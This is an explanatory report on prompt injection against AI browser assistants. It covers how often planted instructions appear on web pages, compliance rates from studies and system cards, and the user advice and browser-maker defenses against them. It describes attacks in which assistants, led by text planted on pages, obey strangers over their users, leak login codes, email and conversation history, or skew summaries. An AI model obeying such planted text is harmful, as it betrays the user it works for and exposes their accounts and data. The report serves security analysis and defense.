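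Khodayari and colleagues searched for phrases, so they could miss instructions in other languages, disguised spelling or unfamiliar wording. They did not search pictures, and they describe their count as a lower bound. Of the instructions they found, 99% are for the AI to abandon its task, but many of their search terms are variations on that demand. Comment 27 is a polite request for two favors, addressed to any AI processing the page. It contains no instruction to ignore anything, so the search might well have missed it.

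In the resume study, a search for explicit instructions would have missed more than nine in ten of the manipulated resumes, which suggests how large this gap could be. Nobody has yet compared visible and extracted text this way across the web, and even that comparison would miss instructions planted in visible text.

The data are also getting old, since the crawl dates from October 2025. Most of the assistants now on sale that can take actions for users became widely available later, giving attackers more reason to plant instructions.

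Finally, a website can recognize an AI agent and send it a different page from the one that people and ordinary crawlers receive. Security researchers call this cloaking, and an archive can't record it. Cloaking requires control of the server, so it would hide instructions planted by site operators, not by commenters. Missing social media makes user-written text look safer than it is, and cloaking does the same for site operators' text, so the two gaps skew a comparison of these sources in opposite directions.

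## How often assistants obey planted instructions

The compliance rate is the share of trials in which a model follows a planted instruction instead of its task. Published rates range from below 0.1% to above 90%, depending largely on who wrote the instruction and how well they knew the target. Most instructions found on real web pages are crude, and their compliance rates are typically nearer the low end.

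### Summaries of pages with real planted text

Khodayari and colleagues removed duplicates from the instructions they had found in their web crawl and server searches, drew 100 at random and took one page for each. They gave every page to 13 language models in four page representations and asked for a summary, making 5,200 runs in total. They read each answer to see whether the model had followed the planted instruction and whether it had pointed it out.

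The models obeyed in 81 runs, or 1.6%. The rate varied with the form in which the page reached the model:

| Page representation | Model obeyed | Run failed with an error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| HTML | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Structured snapshot | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| Raw response | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Small models obeyed most often, in 4.2% of runs overall and 8% of runs on plain text. This matters for browsers because small models can run on the user's device, as Apple's does in Firefox on newer iPhones, although the researchers did not list Apple's model among the families they tested. Large open models, which anyone can download, obeyed in 1.2% of runs. Medium-sized open models obeyed in 0.6%, as did closed models, which run only on their makers' servers.

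The figure for closed models is the most relevant to the best-known browser assistants, but it is based on only five runs, out of 800, in which the models obeyed. The ranges in the paper imply that all five were on plain text, so the closed models obeyed in 2.5% of their 200 plain-text runs and in none of the other 600.

These trials tested only one step, in which a model reads a page and summarizes it. Finished products add standing instructions and filters that may make a model less likely to obey planted instructions, but longer tasks give it more chances to do so. The tested models are also older than those in current products.

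### Why plain text makes models more obedient

In plain text, a hidden sentence looks the same as the visible ones, while HTML includes the code that hides it. That code is a useful warning, since there is rarely an honest reason to hide an instruction to an AI. A structured snapshot also keeps some clues.

This explanation from Khodayari and colleagues fits their results, but they did not test it separately, for example by adding and removing the hiding code on the same page. If they are right, richer formats should help less against comment 27 in Nora's thread when its demands are in ordinary black text, because there is no hiding code to give them away.

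Some of the low rates also understate how often models obey planted instructions. Many HTML and raw responses were too long for a model to accept, and a model that fails before it writes a summary has neither obeyed the planted instruction nor resisted it. Excluding the failed runs raises compliance from 1.1% to about 1.4% on HTML and from 0.2% to about 0.3% on raw responses. Both rates are still well below the rate for plain text, so the failures explain only a small part of the gap.

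Another distortion may work in the opposite direction. Converting a page to plain text normally removes code comments and server headers, where many real planted instructions are. If the sample included instructions in those places, the model never received them, and the 3.9% understates how often models follow the instructions they do receive.

### Warning about an instruction and following it anyway

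The closed models pointed out the planted instruction in 25.1% of runs, compared with 20.7% for medium-sized models, 13.8% for large ones and 4.8% for small ones. In about 70% of their runs, the closed models neither obeyed the instruction nor mentioned it, so a user who sees no warning can't conclude that the page contained no planted instruction.

In six runs, a model identified the planted instruction and still followed it. Some answers switched to German or adopted a style specified on the page, and others gave the requested output with a warning about the page.

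The researchers did not establish why this happened, but the way language models work suggests an explanation. A model writes its answer piece by piece, with the planted text in its input the whole time. Writing a warning doesn't delete the instruction or stop the program, so the instruction can still affect the sentences that follow. The model may also have treated a request for German as harmless enough to grant. For a warning to work as a defense, a developer needs separate software that reacts to it, for example by discarding the answer.

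### A fake page about bin collections

*Hidden prompts in web content* (Saxton, 2026) describes a small test of a more recent system in September 2026. The test used a fake council page about bin collections with six instructions for AI readers. One was to say that the £52 annual subscription was free. Others were to run a command, write a file and email private configuration files to an outside address.

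The text converter passed four of the six instructions to the model: one in white-on-white text, one in an invisible block, one in a one-pixel element and one in a visible note to AI assistants. It dropped the other two, which were in a code comment and an image description.

Saxton asked about the bins from a phone, through a run set up like a scheduled job, and through a research agent that could run commands and send email. In all three cases, the AI gave the correct price, listed the four instructions as untrusted and carried out none of them. Saxton then checked the system and found no new files, tasks, emails or agents.

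This is encouraging, but three runs with four instructions each are too few to establish a low rate. Even if the twelve trials were independent, a model that obeyed one instruction in five would pass such a test about 7% of the time. Saxton doesn't rely on the result either, writing that "a refusal the model chooses is a behaviour, not a control". The system also uses a program outside the model to block it from writing, sending or running anything after it has read a page.

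### Attacks written by experts

Most of the people who planted the instructions found in the web crawl weren't targeting a particular assistant and probably never learned whether their text worked. Nearly all of them told the AI to abandon its task, which is easy to recognize. An expert, however, can test different wordings on a model and keep the ones that work.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports how often the model obeyed planted instructions in a browser. Professional testers wrote attacks for 110 browsing tasks, using an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, to find ones that worked. Anthropic then tried the attacks on newer models, with ten attempts per task. Fable 5.1 obeyed in 29 of 1,100 attempts (2.64%) without filters, and never obeyed with Anthropic's strongest filters on.

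Claude Sonnet 5, a less capable model, resisted planted instructions better than the newest model, Fable 5.1, obeying in only 0.28% of attempts without filters. Part of the reason is that Fable 5.1 hands some requests to older models when a separate safety check flags a possible cybersecurity or biology risk. Older models gave the answer in 21 of the 29 successful attacks. When Fable 5.1 itself answered, it obeyed in roughly 0.9% of attempts.

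The testers did not adapt these browser attacks to Fable 5.1 or its filters, so the zero doesn't show that a determined attacker would fail. Anthropic warns that fixed collections of attacks can create a false sense of security. It cites a 2025 paper by Nasr and colleagues, *The attacker moves second*, on attacks that got past existing defenses by adapting to them.

For a harder test, Anthropic used Shade, an automated attacker built by the security company Gray Swan. Shade learns from its earlier attempts which attacks work on a set of tasks, then gets 200 attempts at each task. The table compares Shade's results with those of the browser test. "Filters" means a check on incoming text in both tests, plus a check on actions in the browser test.

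| Test | Fable 5.1, no filters | Fable 5.1, filters | Opus 5, no filters | Opus 5, filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browsing, fixed attacks | 2.64% | 0% | 2.09% | 0% |
| Controlling a computer screen, Shade | 0.07% | 0.07% | 0.18% | 0.18% |
| Coding, first version of Shade | 9.26% | 2.05% | 2.68% | 0.39% |
| Coding, stronger version of Shade | 56.87% | 12.80% | 90.93% | 18.21% |

The two coding rows use the same 40 tasks and the same number of attempts. Gray Swan changed only the attacker, training it for longer and on more varied attacks, and Opus 5's compliance rate rose from under 3% to over 90%. A low rate therefore measures a model's resistance to one particular attacker, and a stronger attacker may succeed far more often.

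Anthropic rightly calls the coding test highly permissive. Gray Swan trained Shade on the same tasks used in the test, while an attacker posting on a forum doesn't know what Nora will ask or how her assistant is set up. Coding agents also read different material from browser assistants. The 57% figure shows how much room attackers have to improve, but for these reasons it isn't an estimate of the risk in summarizing a thread.

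The stronger attacker succeeded against Fable 5.1 only when Opus 4.8, an older model, answered in its place. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. This comparison may be unfair to Opus 4.8, because the safety check sends it the requests that look most like hacking.

### Comparing companies

Gray Swan runs public contests in which people attack AI models. It built a benchmark from 1,804 contest attacks that had worked well across several models. The benchmark covers coding, the use of software tools and screen control. It measures the chance that an attacker succeeds within a given number of attempts.

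Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 1.0% of the time against Fable 5.1 and 9.2% against Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, the lowest rate for a model not made by Anthropic. Most of the other models had rates between 24% and 53%. Anthropic published these figures and helped develop the benchmark, so it has an interest in the comparison, but Gray Swan ran the tests.

Scores on this benchmark also change as the attacks do. When Opus 5 came out, The Decoder, a technology news site, reported an attack success rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts. By September, Gray Swan's test had nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, and the rate for Opus 5 was 4.8%. The Decoder also reported that no attacks had succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios with safeguards on. The later browser test found a rate of about 2% without safeguards.

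According to Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, OpenAI reported in October that its GPT-6 Sol model resisted 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones. About 1 indirect attack in 35 therefore succeeded. This is close to Fable 5.1's unfiltered browser rate, but the tests used different attacks, so the two rates don't show which model is safer.

All of these models now have successors. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) appeared on November 9 and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on November 17, while Google's strongest public model is now Gemini 4. Newer models usually resist planted instructions better, but the results for Sonnet 5 and Fable 5.1 show that this is not always true. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in late September, reports that the model did as well as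 Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test but was more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

Assistants have still become much better at resisting planted instructions over the year. VentureBeat reported that when Claude Opus 4.6 controlled a computer screen in tests published in February 2026, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. With 200 attempts, attackers succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In the September screen tests, only 0.07% of attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded, though the two sets of tests may not have been identical.

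Tests of finished products are less reassuring. *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the security company LayerX got all six AI browsers and extensions it tested to leak login details. Wang and colleagues also found high leak rates on imitation Reddit pages, though their tasks were easier to attack than a request for a summary.

### Training a model to ignore planted instructions

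Developers make models less likely to obey planted instructions partly by training them on tasks in which a web page contains one. In one common method, developers pair two answers to the same task, one that follows the planted instruction and one that does what the user asked, and train the model to make the second kind more likely. In another, the model attempts each task many times, and software rewards the attempts that complete the user's task without obeying the planted instruction.

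This protects the user wherever the model runs, including in a summarizer with no other defenses. It also works against harms in which the assistant takes no action, such as a summary that gives a brand of sealant undeserved praise, if the training examples include such harms.

A model trained on examples of planted instructions becomes good at recognizing similar ones, so attackers look for instructions unlike those examples. Anthropic has tested its browser extension against an attacker that tries and combines many techniques known to work, making 100 attempts in each test environment. Such tests find gaps that developers can address in the next round of training, but they can't show that no gaps remain.

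Developers can't train a model to ignore every command on a page, because a good summary has to report the legitimate ones. If training makes the model overly cautious, it will leave out useful information or refuse to summarize harmless pages.

### Filters on what comes in and what goes out

A detection filter is separate software that looks for attacks while the assistant works. Anthropic uses two kinds, and both are on in auto mode. The first, which Anthropic calls a probe, checks material such as page text before the model acts on it and flags anything that resembles a planted instruction. The second is auto mode's classifier, which blocks potentially dangerous actions.

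With two filters, an attack has to get past both. If each missed one attack in ten and their mistakes were unrelated, only one attack in a hundred would succeed. But their mistakes may be related, since a request that looks like part of the user's task could fool both.

The action filter does little for a read-only summarizer, because writing a false sentence in a summary is not an action the filter could block. The perfect score in Anthropic's browser test is therefore better evidence about assistants that can act than about misleading summaries.

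The probes helped some models much more than others. Against the stronger version of Shade, they cut Opus 5's compliance rate by about four fifths but Sonnet 5's by only about one fifth, from 19.47% to 15.76%. They reduced Fable 5.1's rate from 56.87% to 12.80%, yet the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 tasks, compared with 38 without probes. Such filters make each attempt less likely to work, but they may not stop an attacker who can keep trying.

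A simple filter could catch most of the instructions now planted on the web. Khodayari and colleagues point out that their collection is highly repetitive, so developers could block much of it by targeting a few dozen templates. They also suggest treating invisible text as a warning sign. An attacker could avoid both filters with a visible, polite request in new words, like the original comment 27.

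False alarms limit how strict a filter can be. Suppose Nora summarizes 20 pages a day and her browser's filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless pages. She would see about 73 false warnings a year. If 1 page in 124,000 contained a planted instruction, as in the web crawl, she would come across one about every 17 years. She would probably have learned to ignore the warnings long before a real one appeared.

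### One person's risk in a year

The same figures give a rough estimate of how often an ordinary user's assistant will obey a planted instruction. When the risk is small, it is approximately

*n* × *p* × *c*

where *n* is the number of pages the person summarizes in a year, *p* is the share of pages with planted instructions and *c* is the compliance rate. For someone who summarizes 20 pages a day with a closed model:

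1. *n* is 20 × 365, or 7,300 summaries a year.
2. *p* is 1 in 124,000, so the person summarizes about 0.059 affected pages a year.
3. *c* is 5 in 800, or about 0.6%, which makes the yearly risk about 0.00037.

That is a chance of roughly 1 in 2,700 a year. The compliance rate depends on only five runs, so the true rate could plausibly be from 0.2% to 1.5%. That uncertainty alone would put the yearly risk between about 1 in 8,400 and 1 in 1,200.

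If the assistant works from plain text, the closed models' rate of 2.5% fits better, and the risk rises to about 1 in 680. For a small model on plain text, the rate is 8% and the risk is about 1 in 210.

For a company with 100 million such users, a chance of 1 in 2,700 means about 37,000 incidents a year, or 100 a day. Most would be a nuisance, because most planted instructions ask for something like random numbers. If every kind of instruction were equally likely to work, about 3,600 incidents would involve promotion and about 30 a request for data. These requests could expose a user's accounts only if the assistant had access to those accounts.

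### When the estimate doesn't apply

The calculation assumes that people choose pages at random from the archive and that attackers don't choose their victims. Neither assumption holds in a targeted attack. Once someone plants an instruction in Nora's thread, the chance that the page contains one rises from 1 in 124,000 to 100%, so her risk equals the compliance rate. That would be 0.6% for a typical instruction from the web crawl, or 2.64% for an expert attack on Fable 5.1 without filters.

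An attacker can also post several comments or keep editing one. If ten attempts each had an independent 2.64% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 23% of the time. In Anthropic's browser test, at least one of ten attempts succeeded in 10 of the 110 tasks, or 9%. The successes were concentrated in a few vulnerable tasks, so repetition helped the attacker less than it would have if the attempts were independent.

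The same clustering makes popular threads more dangerous. If 10,000 people summarize a thread and each has a 0.6% risk, there will be about 60 victims on average. But many readers use the same assistant and click the same button, so the assistant receives nearly the same text each time. A planted instruction may therefore fail for almost all of them, or it could affect thousands.

The estimate is also unreliable for someone who mostly summarizes forum pages, because nobody has measured what share of forum threads contain planted instructions. If the share were, for illustration, 1 in 10,000, a person who summarized 20 threads a day with a closed model would have a yearly risk of about 1 in 220. The real share could be lower on a well-moderated forum or much higher where people post to sell something.

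## What users are told to do, and what each rule would prevent

Most published advice concerns which pages Nora's assistant reads, which accounts it can use, and whether she acts on its answers. She can choose all of these, but she can't change how often the assistant follows planted instructions.

### Who gives what advice

In its safety guide for Claude in Chrome, Anthropic gives the most direct warning about user-generated pages, telling people to avoid unfamiliar websites "or those containing user-generated content from unknown sources". It also recommends making specific requests, using a separate browser profile without access to sensitive accounts, and stopping the task if Claude suddenly brings up unrelated topics or opens unexpected websites. The guide is undated, but it describes an approval setting that Anthropic announced in August 2026.

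OpenAI and Google mention text written by strangers but don't tell users to avoid pages that contain it. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (December 22, 2025) lists forums and social media posts among the places where an agent may encounter planted text. It advises users to limit signed-in access, review confirmation requests carefully and give explicit instructions. OpenAI's undated *Understanding prompt injections* repeats these rules but acknowledges that they "may not prevent every prompt injection".

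In December 2025, Google's security team named user reviews as a source of attacks, but Google's undated help page for auto browse calls monitoring tasks the most important protection. Google's *How Gemini Apps help protect users from malicious content & prompt injection*, also undated, advises users to be careful with content from people they don't know. Its examples are links and shared Gemini chats, not forum threads.

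Microsoft's *Browse with Copilot*, another undated help page, suggests starting with trusted sites and keeping financial and personal details out of the assistant's tasks. It attributes planted instructions to "malicious sites", so readers might not suspect a comment on a legitimate site. Brave's help page says to "avoid sensitive tasks". Mozilla's *Is Smart Window safe and private*, which covers an assistant Mozilla began offering with Firefox 150, describes Mozilla's defenses against planted instructions but gives users no rules about them.

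Perplexity added two controls to Comet in November 2025. AlternativeTo's *Perplexity Comet Assistant adds advanced multitasking and user permission controls* (2025) reports that Comet asks for approval before it clicks links, fills in forms or extracts data. According to AlternativeTo's *Perplexity Comet introduces homepage privacy widget and local data controls* (2025), users can also block the assistant on particular websites or turn off its web actions altogether.

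Organizations get stricter advice. TechNewsWorld's *Gartner Recommends Avoiding AI Browsers — for Now* covers the research firm Gartner's December 2025 report, *Cybersecurity Must Block AI Browsers for Now*, and quotes its authors as saying that security chiefs "must block all AI browsers in the foreseeable future". Thurrott's *Gartner* reports that the firm's definition of an AI browser includes a sidebar that can summarize the page, so the ban would stop summaries too.

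Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) took a different approach the same month, warning that prompt injection may never be "totally mitigated" the way older attacks on databases can be, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*. Security Boulevard's *Prompt Injection Can’t Be Fully Mitigated, NCSC Says Reduce Impact Instead* (2025) reports that the agency wants organizations to focus on limiting the damage. This advice favors rules that still work after a model has obeyed a planted instruction.

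### Eight rules and two kinds of harm

The advice can be reduced to eight rules, which can be tested against two cases. The first is the Comet attack, which went from the user's Perplexity account page to Gmail and ended with a reply on Reddit. The second is a false summary, which requires no account access. For example, a summary might present the sealant from comment 27 as the thread's consensus.

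| Rule | Where it stops the Comet attack | Effect on a false summary | Cost to the user | Main remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Don't summarize pages strangers can edit | Before it starts | Prevents it if a stranger wrote the text | No summaries of threads, reviews or wikis | Text planted by site owners or hidden in links |
| Summarize while signed out or in a separate profile | At Gmail, if not earlier | None | No summaries of pages that require a login | Leaks from connected apps or the conversation |
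| Use a read-only summarizer | At the account page | None | No help with tasks | The user follows bad advice |
| Turn memory off | Nowhere | Keeps it out of later conversations | Less personal answers | Everything in the current conversation |
| Give narrow requests | Nowhere | None | A little more thought | The assistant ignores the request |
| Confirm sensitive actions | At Gmail or the Reddit reply | None | Interruptions | The user approves a harmful action |
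| Check claims and links on the page | Nowhere | Can expose it | Some of the time the summary saved | The page itself is false |
| Ban the tools at work | Before it starts, on work computers | Prevents it on work computers | All the benefits of the tools | Use on personal devices |

### Avoiding the page

Never summarizing user-generated pages would protect a person from the instruction in comment 27, but they would lose summaries of the pages where summaries save the most reading. The rule also wouldn't protect them from instructions planted by site operators, who were responsible for most of those found in the web crawl.

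The rule also covers only pages that the user chooses. An assistant that carries out tasks picks some pages itself, and Google warns on its help page that Gemini decides which sites to use for a task. If Nora asked for help choosing a sealant, her assistant might read the forum thread without her opening it.

Browsers already apply a weaker version of this rule by restricting which sites an assistant can use. In Edge's recommended "Balanced" setting, Copilot works on popular, commonly trusted websites without asking, but asks permission on less familiar ones. This would probably let a Reddit thread through because the site is popular, even though popularity is little indication of who wrote a given comment. The "Strict" setting asks about every site, but someone who has just requested a summary of a thread will presumably say yes.

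A more useful default would be to leave comments out of a summary unless the user asks for them. This could work for news articles and blogs if browsers could reliably tell where the comments begin, but not for forums, where the comments are what the user wants summarized.

### Signing out

Signing out protects the user's accounts even when the model follows an attacker's instructions. OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT Agent on Atlas* explains that in logged-out mode the agent used no existing cookies and could not log in to the user's accounts without specific approval. In the Comet attack, a logged-out assistant would have found a login page instead of a mailbox, and would have had no Reddit account to reply from.

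The rule's weakness is that users must decide when to apply it. In October 2025 Willison quoted OpenAI's security chief as recommending logged-in mode for well-defined actions on "very trusted sites". Many people would count Reddit or a favorite forum as very trusted because they trust the site without thinking about each commenter.

OpenAI's advice also still refers to logged-out mode in Atlas, which the company retired in August 2026. Someone who now uses ChatGPT in their regular Chrome browser needs another way to keep it out of their accounts, such as the separate browser in OpenAI's desktop app. Microsoft tells Copilot users to delete all their cookies or start a new browser profile. Deleting cookies would sign them out of nearly every website, so a new profile is less disruptive when they only want a summary.

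A new profile doesn't disconnect apps from the user's account with the assistant. If Nora has connected Gmail to Gemini and signs in to Gemini in the new profile, Gemini may still be able to access her mail. The attack through Firefox's summary button used this kind of connection, between Copilot and the user's email.

The conversation can leak as well. Brave's *Indirect Prompt Injection remains a fundamental security challenge for AI*, from June 2026, describes a test of Tabstack, a Mozilla service that lets AI agents browse the web. Brave's researchers asked it to summarize a page where they had hidden instructions. Instead of writing the summary, Tabstack opened a form on another site, filled in the conversation history and submitted it, without using any of the user's accounts. Mozilla confirmed a fix on June 1, and Brave verified it.

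Signing out doesn't protect against flaws in the browser either. Trail of Bits found that many AI browsers run versions of Chromium that are weeks or months behind on security patches, and warned that attackers could combine planted instructions with the unpatched flaws to take over the browser. Installing updates promptly would help, but only once the browser's maker releases them.

A browser could easily summarize public pages in a signed-out session by default. It could ask before using an account to read a page behind a login.

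### Read-only summaries and memory

A read-only summarizer stops the Comet attack at the first step because it can't open the account page. Someone who wants only a summary loses nothing by using one. Chaikin and Sahib make the same point when they question why a browser needs access to email and every signed-in site just to summarize a Reddit discussion.

Browser makers could apply this rule by limiting the summary button to summarizing. Atlas came close, since its sidebar could explain a page but ChatGPT wouldn't click anything until the user switched to agent mode. In Chrome, the user can turn off "Let Gemini browse for you", and Comet has a similar switch. These switches stop the assistant from acting in the browser, but they may leave connected apps and memory in place.

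A tool that can't act can still suggest something harmful. In the June 2026 tests, Brave's researchers also planted instructions in a document read by Cotypist, a program that suggests the next words as a person types. Cotypist then suggested false text and displayed login details from the user's material. It inserted nothing until the user pressed a key to accept the suggestion, which is why Brave considered the risk more manageable than Tabstack's.

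The security company Adversa AI recommended either disabling persistent memory or enforcing logged-out mode in its assessment *ChatGPT Atlas Agent Security Risks*. Disabling memory can stop a misleading summary from affecting later answers, but it would not have stopped the Comet attack.

Mozilla's *Memories in Smart Window* explains that turning memories off for one chat in Firefox stops the assistant from using them there, but Firefox may still create new ones from that chat. To prevent this, the user has to turn off learning from chats in the main settings. Learning from browsing has a separate switch. Deleting browsing history and chats doesn't delete the memories.

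Smart Window can't store a memory on request, so a planted instruction to remember a brand should fail, although Firefox could still form a memory from a conversation about that brand. Brave shows users each memory its assistant proposes to save and lets them undo it. A stricter default would save nothing from a conversation in which the assistant has read a stranger's text.

Mozilla's Smart Window labels conversations that involve untrusted content or private data, and Firefox uses the labels to determine when to restrict the assistant's actions. The user doesn't have to judge the page or change a setting.

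### Narrow requests and confirmations

OpenAI advises against requests such as "review my emails and take whatever action is needed", because they make it easier for a planted instruction to influence the agent. But the victims in the Comet and Tabstack tests asked only for a summary of one page. In OpenAI's own demonstration, the user asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply. A planted email made it send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead.

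A narrow request helps software that compares the assistant's actions with the user's goal. Summarizing a thread doesn't require opening Gmail, but a request to "deal with anything urgent" might. Clicking a summary button is already a narrow request, so the browser could limit the assistant to the powers it needs to summarize.

Confirmation prompts could stop the Comet attack at different points, depending on the browser. According to Microsoft's *Considerations for Safe Agentic Browsing* (October 23, 2025), Edge asks before continuing on sensitive sites such as email, banking and health services, which would interrupt the attack at Gmail. Chrome aims to ask before sending messages and submitting forms, so it would be more likely to stop the assistant at the Reddit reply. The user could then notice their email address and a login code in a comment they never asked for.

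Comet's approval system may offer less protection. *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, published three months after AlternativeTo's report, says that Comet proceeds on its own once a task has started. Both accounts could be right if one approval covers a whole task. In that case, a user who approved the summary would not be asked again before the assistant opened Gmail.

Browser makers disagree about how often to ask users for permission. Microsoft offers "Allow once", which it calls the safest option, and "Always allow", which would cover every future comment on a site. Brave asks when a second model flags an action as risky. It doesn't ask site by site because, in its experience, repeated, uninformative prompts teach people to ignore warnings.

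In August 2026, Anthropic announced in *Claude in Chrome is generally available* that Claude would carry out actions it judged safe without asking, though users can switch back to manual approval. Anthropic reports that with its probes and action classifier on, no attack in its current tests succeeded against Sonnet 5 or Opus 5, and 0.3% succeeded against Fable 5. These are good results, but they concern the actions Claude takes rather than false summaries.

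### Checking the page, or banning the tool

For users who still want a summary, checking it against the page is the only rule that can expose false claims. Nora could search the thread for the sealant's name and find that only comment 27 recommends it. This takes a minute for one claim and much longer for a whole summary. She would have to read the thread to find what the assistant left out.

Checking a summary against the page works poorly when the page itself contains the lie. If a README includes a malicious setup step, the reader will find that the summary matches it. The same is true of a fake support number, so the reader has to look up the number on the company's own website, without using a link from the summary.

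A browser could make checking much faster by linking each claim to its source comment and showing who posted that comment and when. Makers have instead concentrated on links and suspicious text. OpenAI asks ChatGPT users to approve certain links before it visits them. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) lists link cleaning among the fixed defenses for Gemini in Google's office apps. Google also says Gemini sometimes warns the user and leaves suspicious content out of an answer. These measures could remove a phishing link, but praise for a sealant would probably pass as harmless.

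A workplace ban prevents both the theft and the false summary on computers the employer controls. Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use* lists Gartner's reasons besides planted instructions, including mistaken purchases, stolen passwords and employees who have the AI complete their security training. Security Boulevard's *Gartner’s AI Browser Ban* (2025) calls the ban futile because the technology "has already infiltrated every corner of the enterprise". An employee could also paste a thread into a chatbot on their own phone, and comment 27 would then be part of the user's own message.

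A company can restrict the tools without banning them. Anthropic lets administrators limit Claude to approved websites, although this won't help if strangers can post on an approved site. Claude in Chrome is off by default for organizations that have enabled Anthropic's settings for HIPAA, the US health privacy law. Even after an owner turns it on, it can't open any site until the owner allows specific sites or changes the default policy. Other makers could copy this arrangement for any workplace with confidential data.

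### Brave's proposals to browser makers

In their August 2025 post on Comet, Chaikin and Sahib addressed browser makers, not users. They made four proposals:

1. The browser should separate the user's request from the page's text when it sends them to the model, and should always treat the page as untrusted.
2. Software should check each action the model proposes against what the user asked for.
3. The assistant should need the user's explicit approval for sensitive actions. For example, it should always ask right before sending an email, and it should never click past a warning about an insecure connection.
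4. The browser should keep agent browsing apart from ordinary browsing, so that nobody can enter the riskier mode by accident.

The first proposal is the hardest to build because the model still receives the user's request and the page as one stream of text. Chrome uses spotlighting, a technique that directs the model to prioritize the user's instructions over the page's. Microsoft was testing it for Edge in October 2025.

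Willison considers a research design called CaMeL the most credible approach. It makes a plan from the user's request alone and restricts what untrusted text can change. Chrome's developers say it partly inspired their action checker.

In Parker's description of that checker, Gemini's main model reads the page and proposes an action, and a separate model, the User Alignment Critic, decides whether the action serves the user's goal. The critic receives only a description of the action, not the page's text, so comment 27 can't reach it directly. If Gemini proposed opening Nora's mail to summarize a forum thread, the critic should reject the action. Brave uses a similar checker but warns that a planted instruction could lead the first model to write something that misleads the second.

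Google also designed Chrome to limit the agent to sites relevant to its task. The agent would have read-only access to some of these sites and could also click and type on others. But Google first built a simpler version without the read-only list. This may explain why Gemini could still read frames from other sites in Roesner and Kohlbrenner's tests in early 2026.

Perplexity has put more emphasis on detecting attacks. The Decoder's *Perplexity's BrowseSafe tries to patch the gaping security holes* (2025) describes BrowseSafe, the company's system for scanning pages for planted instructions. The table shows how far six products have adopted the other three proposals.

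| Product | Checks actions against the request | Asks before sensitive actions | Keeps agent browsing apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brave | Yes, with a second model | When the checker flags one | Yes, in a separate profile |
| Gemini in Chrome | Yes, with a second model | Yes, including messages and purchases | No, it can use signed-in sites |
| Copilot in Edge | Yes, if a site seems unrelated to the task | Yes, including emails and purchases | No, it uses existing cookies |
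| Claude in Chrome | Yes, with a classifier | For some actions, or for all if the user chooses | No, it uses existing logins |
| ChatGPT | OpenAI describes only general monitoring | Yes, including emails and purchases | Optional, in the desktop app's browser |
| Comet | Not documented | Yes, since November 2025 | Not documented |

Isolation has spread the least, although it would have protected the mailbox in the Comet attack without relying on a model's judgment. This is probably because it conflicts with what makers are selling, an assistant that can use the customer's accounts. Google partly isolates Gemini Spark, an agent that sometimes works in a separate remote browser. When a website there requires a login, Spark stops until the user takes over. But in the user's own Chrome, Spark can use every site where the user is signed in.

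### Whose job it is

The case for giving users advice is that they need some protection now and can't wait for a complete fix if the NCSC is right that models may never be fully reliable. Signing out works immediately and with any model. Users also know things the browser doesn't, such as which accounts matter most to them and whether they are about to buy something or run a command.

Critics think the advice makes users responsible for security that the manufacturer should provide. When OpenAI launched Atlas in October 2025, Willison wrote that its main defense seemed to be "expecting the user to carefully watch what agent mode is doing at all times". Zenity Labs objected to letting "unaware users" choose between logged-in and logged-out mode, and argued that trusting users with security decisions "never ends well".

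The companies' terms support the critics. Google tells users of auto browse that they are responsible for Gemini's actions, including mistakes and unexpected purchases. Anthropic holds users responsible for everything Claude does for them in the browser, including messages it sends.

Anthropic's advice is also hard to reconcile with its marketing. The August announcement presents Claude in Chrome as a way to work in internal company dashboards and vendor portals with the user's existing logins, but the safety guide strongly advises against using it to access work accounts with sensitive company data. An employee could follow that advice and still use the product as advertised only if the dashboards and portals contained no sensitive data.

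The critics are right about most of the rules, because browser makers could run summaries without access to accounts, prevent the summary button from taking actions, and avoid saving memories from strangers' text. None of this requires a breakthrough in AI, and Brave already isolates its agent by default. Until other makers do the same, the advice to sign out is worthwhile. But no setting can determine whether a sealant, a phone number or a setup step is safe to trust, so users will still have to do some checking, even in a well-designed browser.

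## Whether people can follow the guidance

To follow the rule against summarizing pages that strangers can edit, Nora has to recognize such a page each time she opens one, remember the rule before she clicks the summary button, and read 40 comments herself. No published study appears to have tested whether people who know the rule follow it, but researchers have studied parts of the task and some similar rules.

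### What the rule asks of a reader

A forum thread is easy to recognize as user-generated, but Nora may miss the comments far below a news article if she clicks "summarize" before scrolling down. People are also poor at telling who put something on a page. In *SusBench* (2025), a study of manipulative web design, researchers inserted deceptive elements into websites, and 25 of 29 participants believed the elements came from the websites themselves.

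The summary button looks the same on every page, so it doesn't remind users of the guidance, and many have never heard of it. The National Cybersecurity Alliance (2025) surveyed more than 6,500 people in seven countries and found that 65% used AI and that most had no training in its risks.

Following the rule takes the most time on long threads, and Nora would almost never see a benefit. At the web crawl's rate of 1 page in 124,000, she would skip about 124,000 summaries for each planted instruction she avoided. If a summary saves two minutes, that is more than 4,000 hours, or about two years of full-time work, and most of those instructions would only have spoiled the summary. The rate on forum threads is unknown and could be much higher. Someone who drops the rule after a month may be careless, or may have noticed that it has never helped.

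### Why looking first doesn't settle it

Even a careful reader who looks over a page before summarizing it will miss hidden text, and most of the planted instructions that Khodayari and colleagues collected were hidden. Nora could search the page's source code, but that would probably take her longer than reading the thread.

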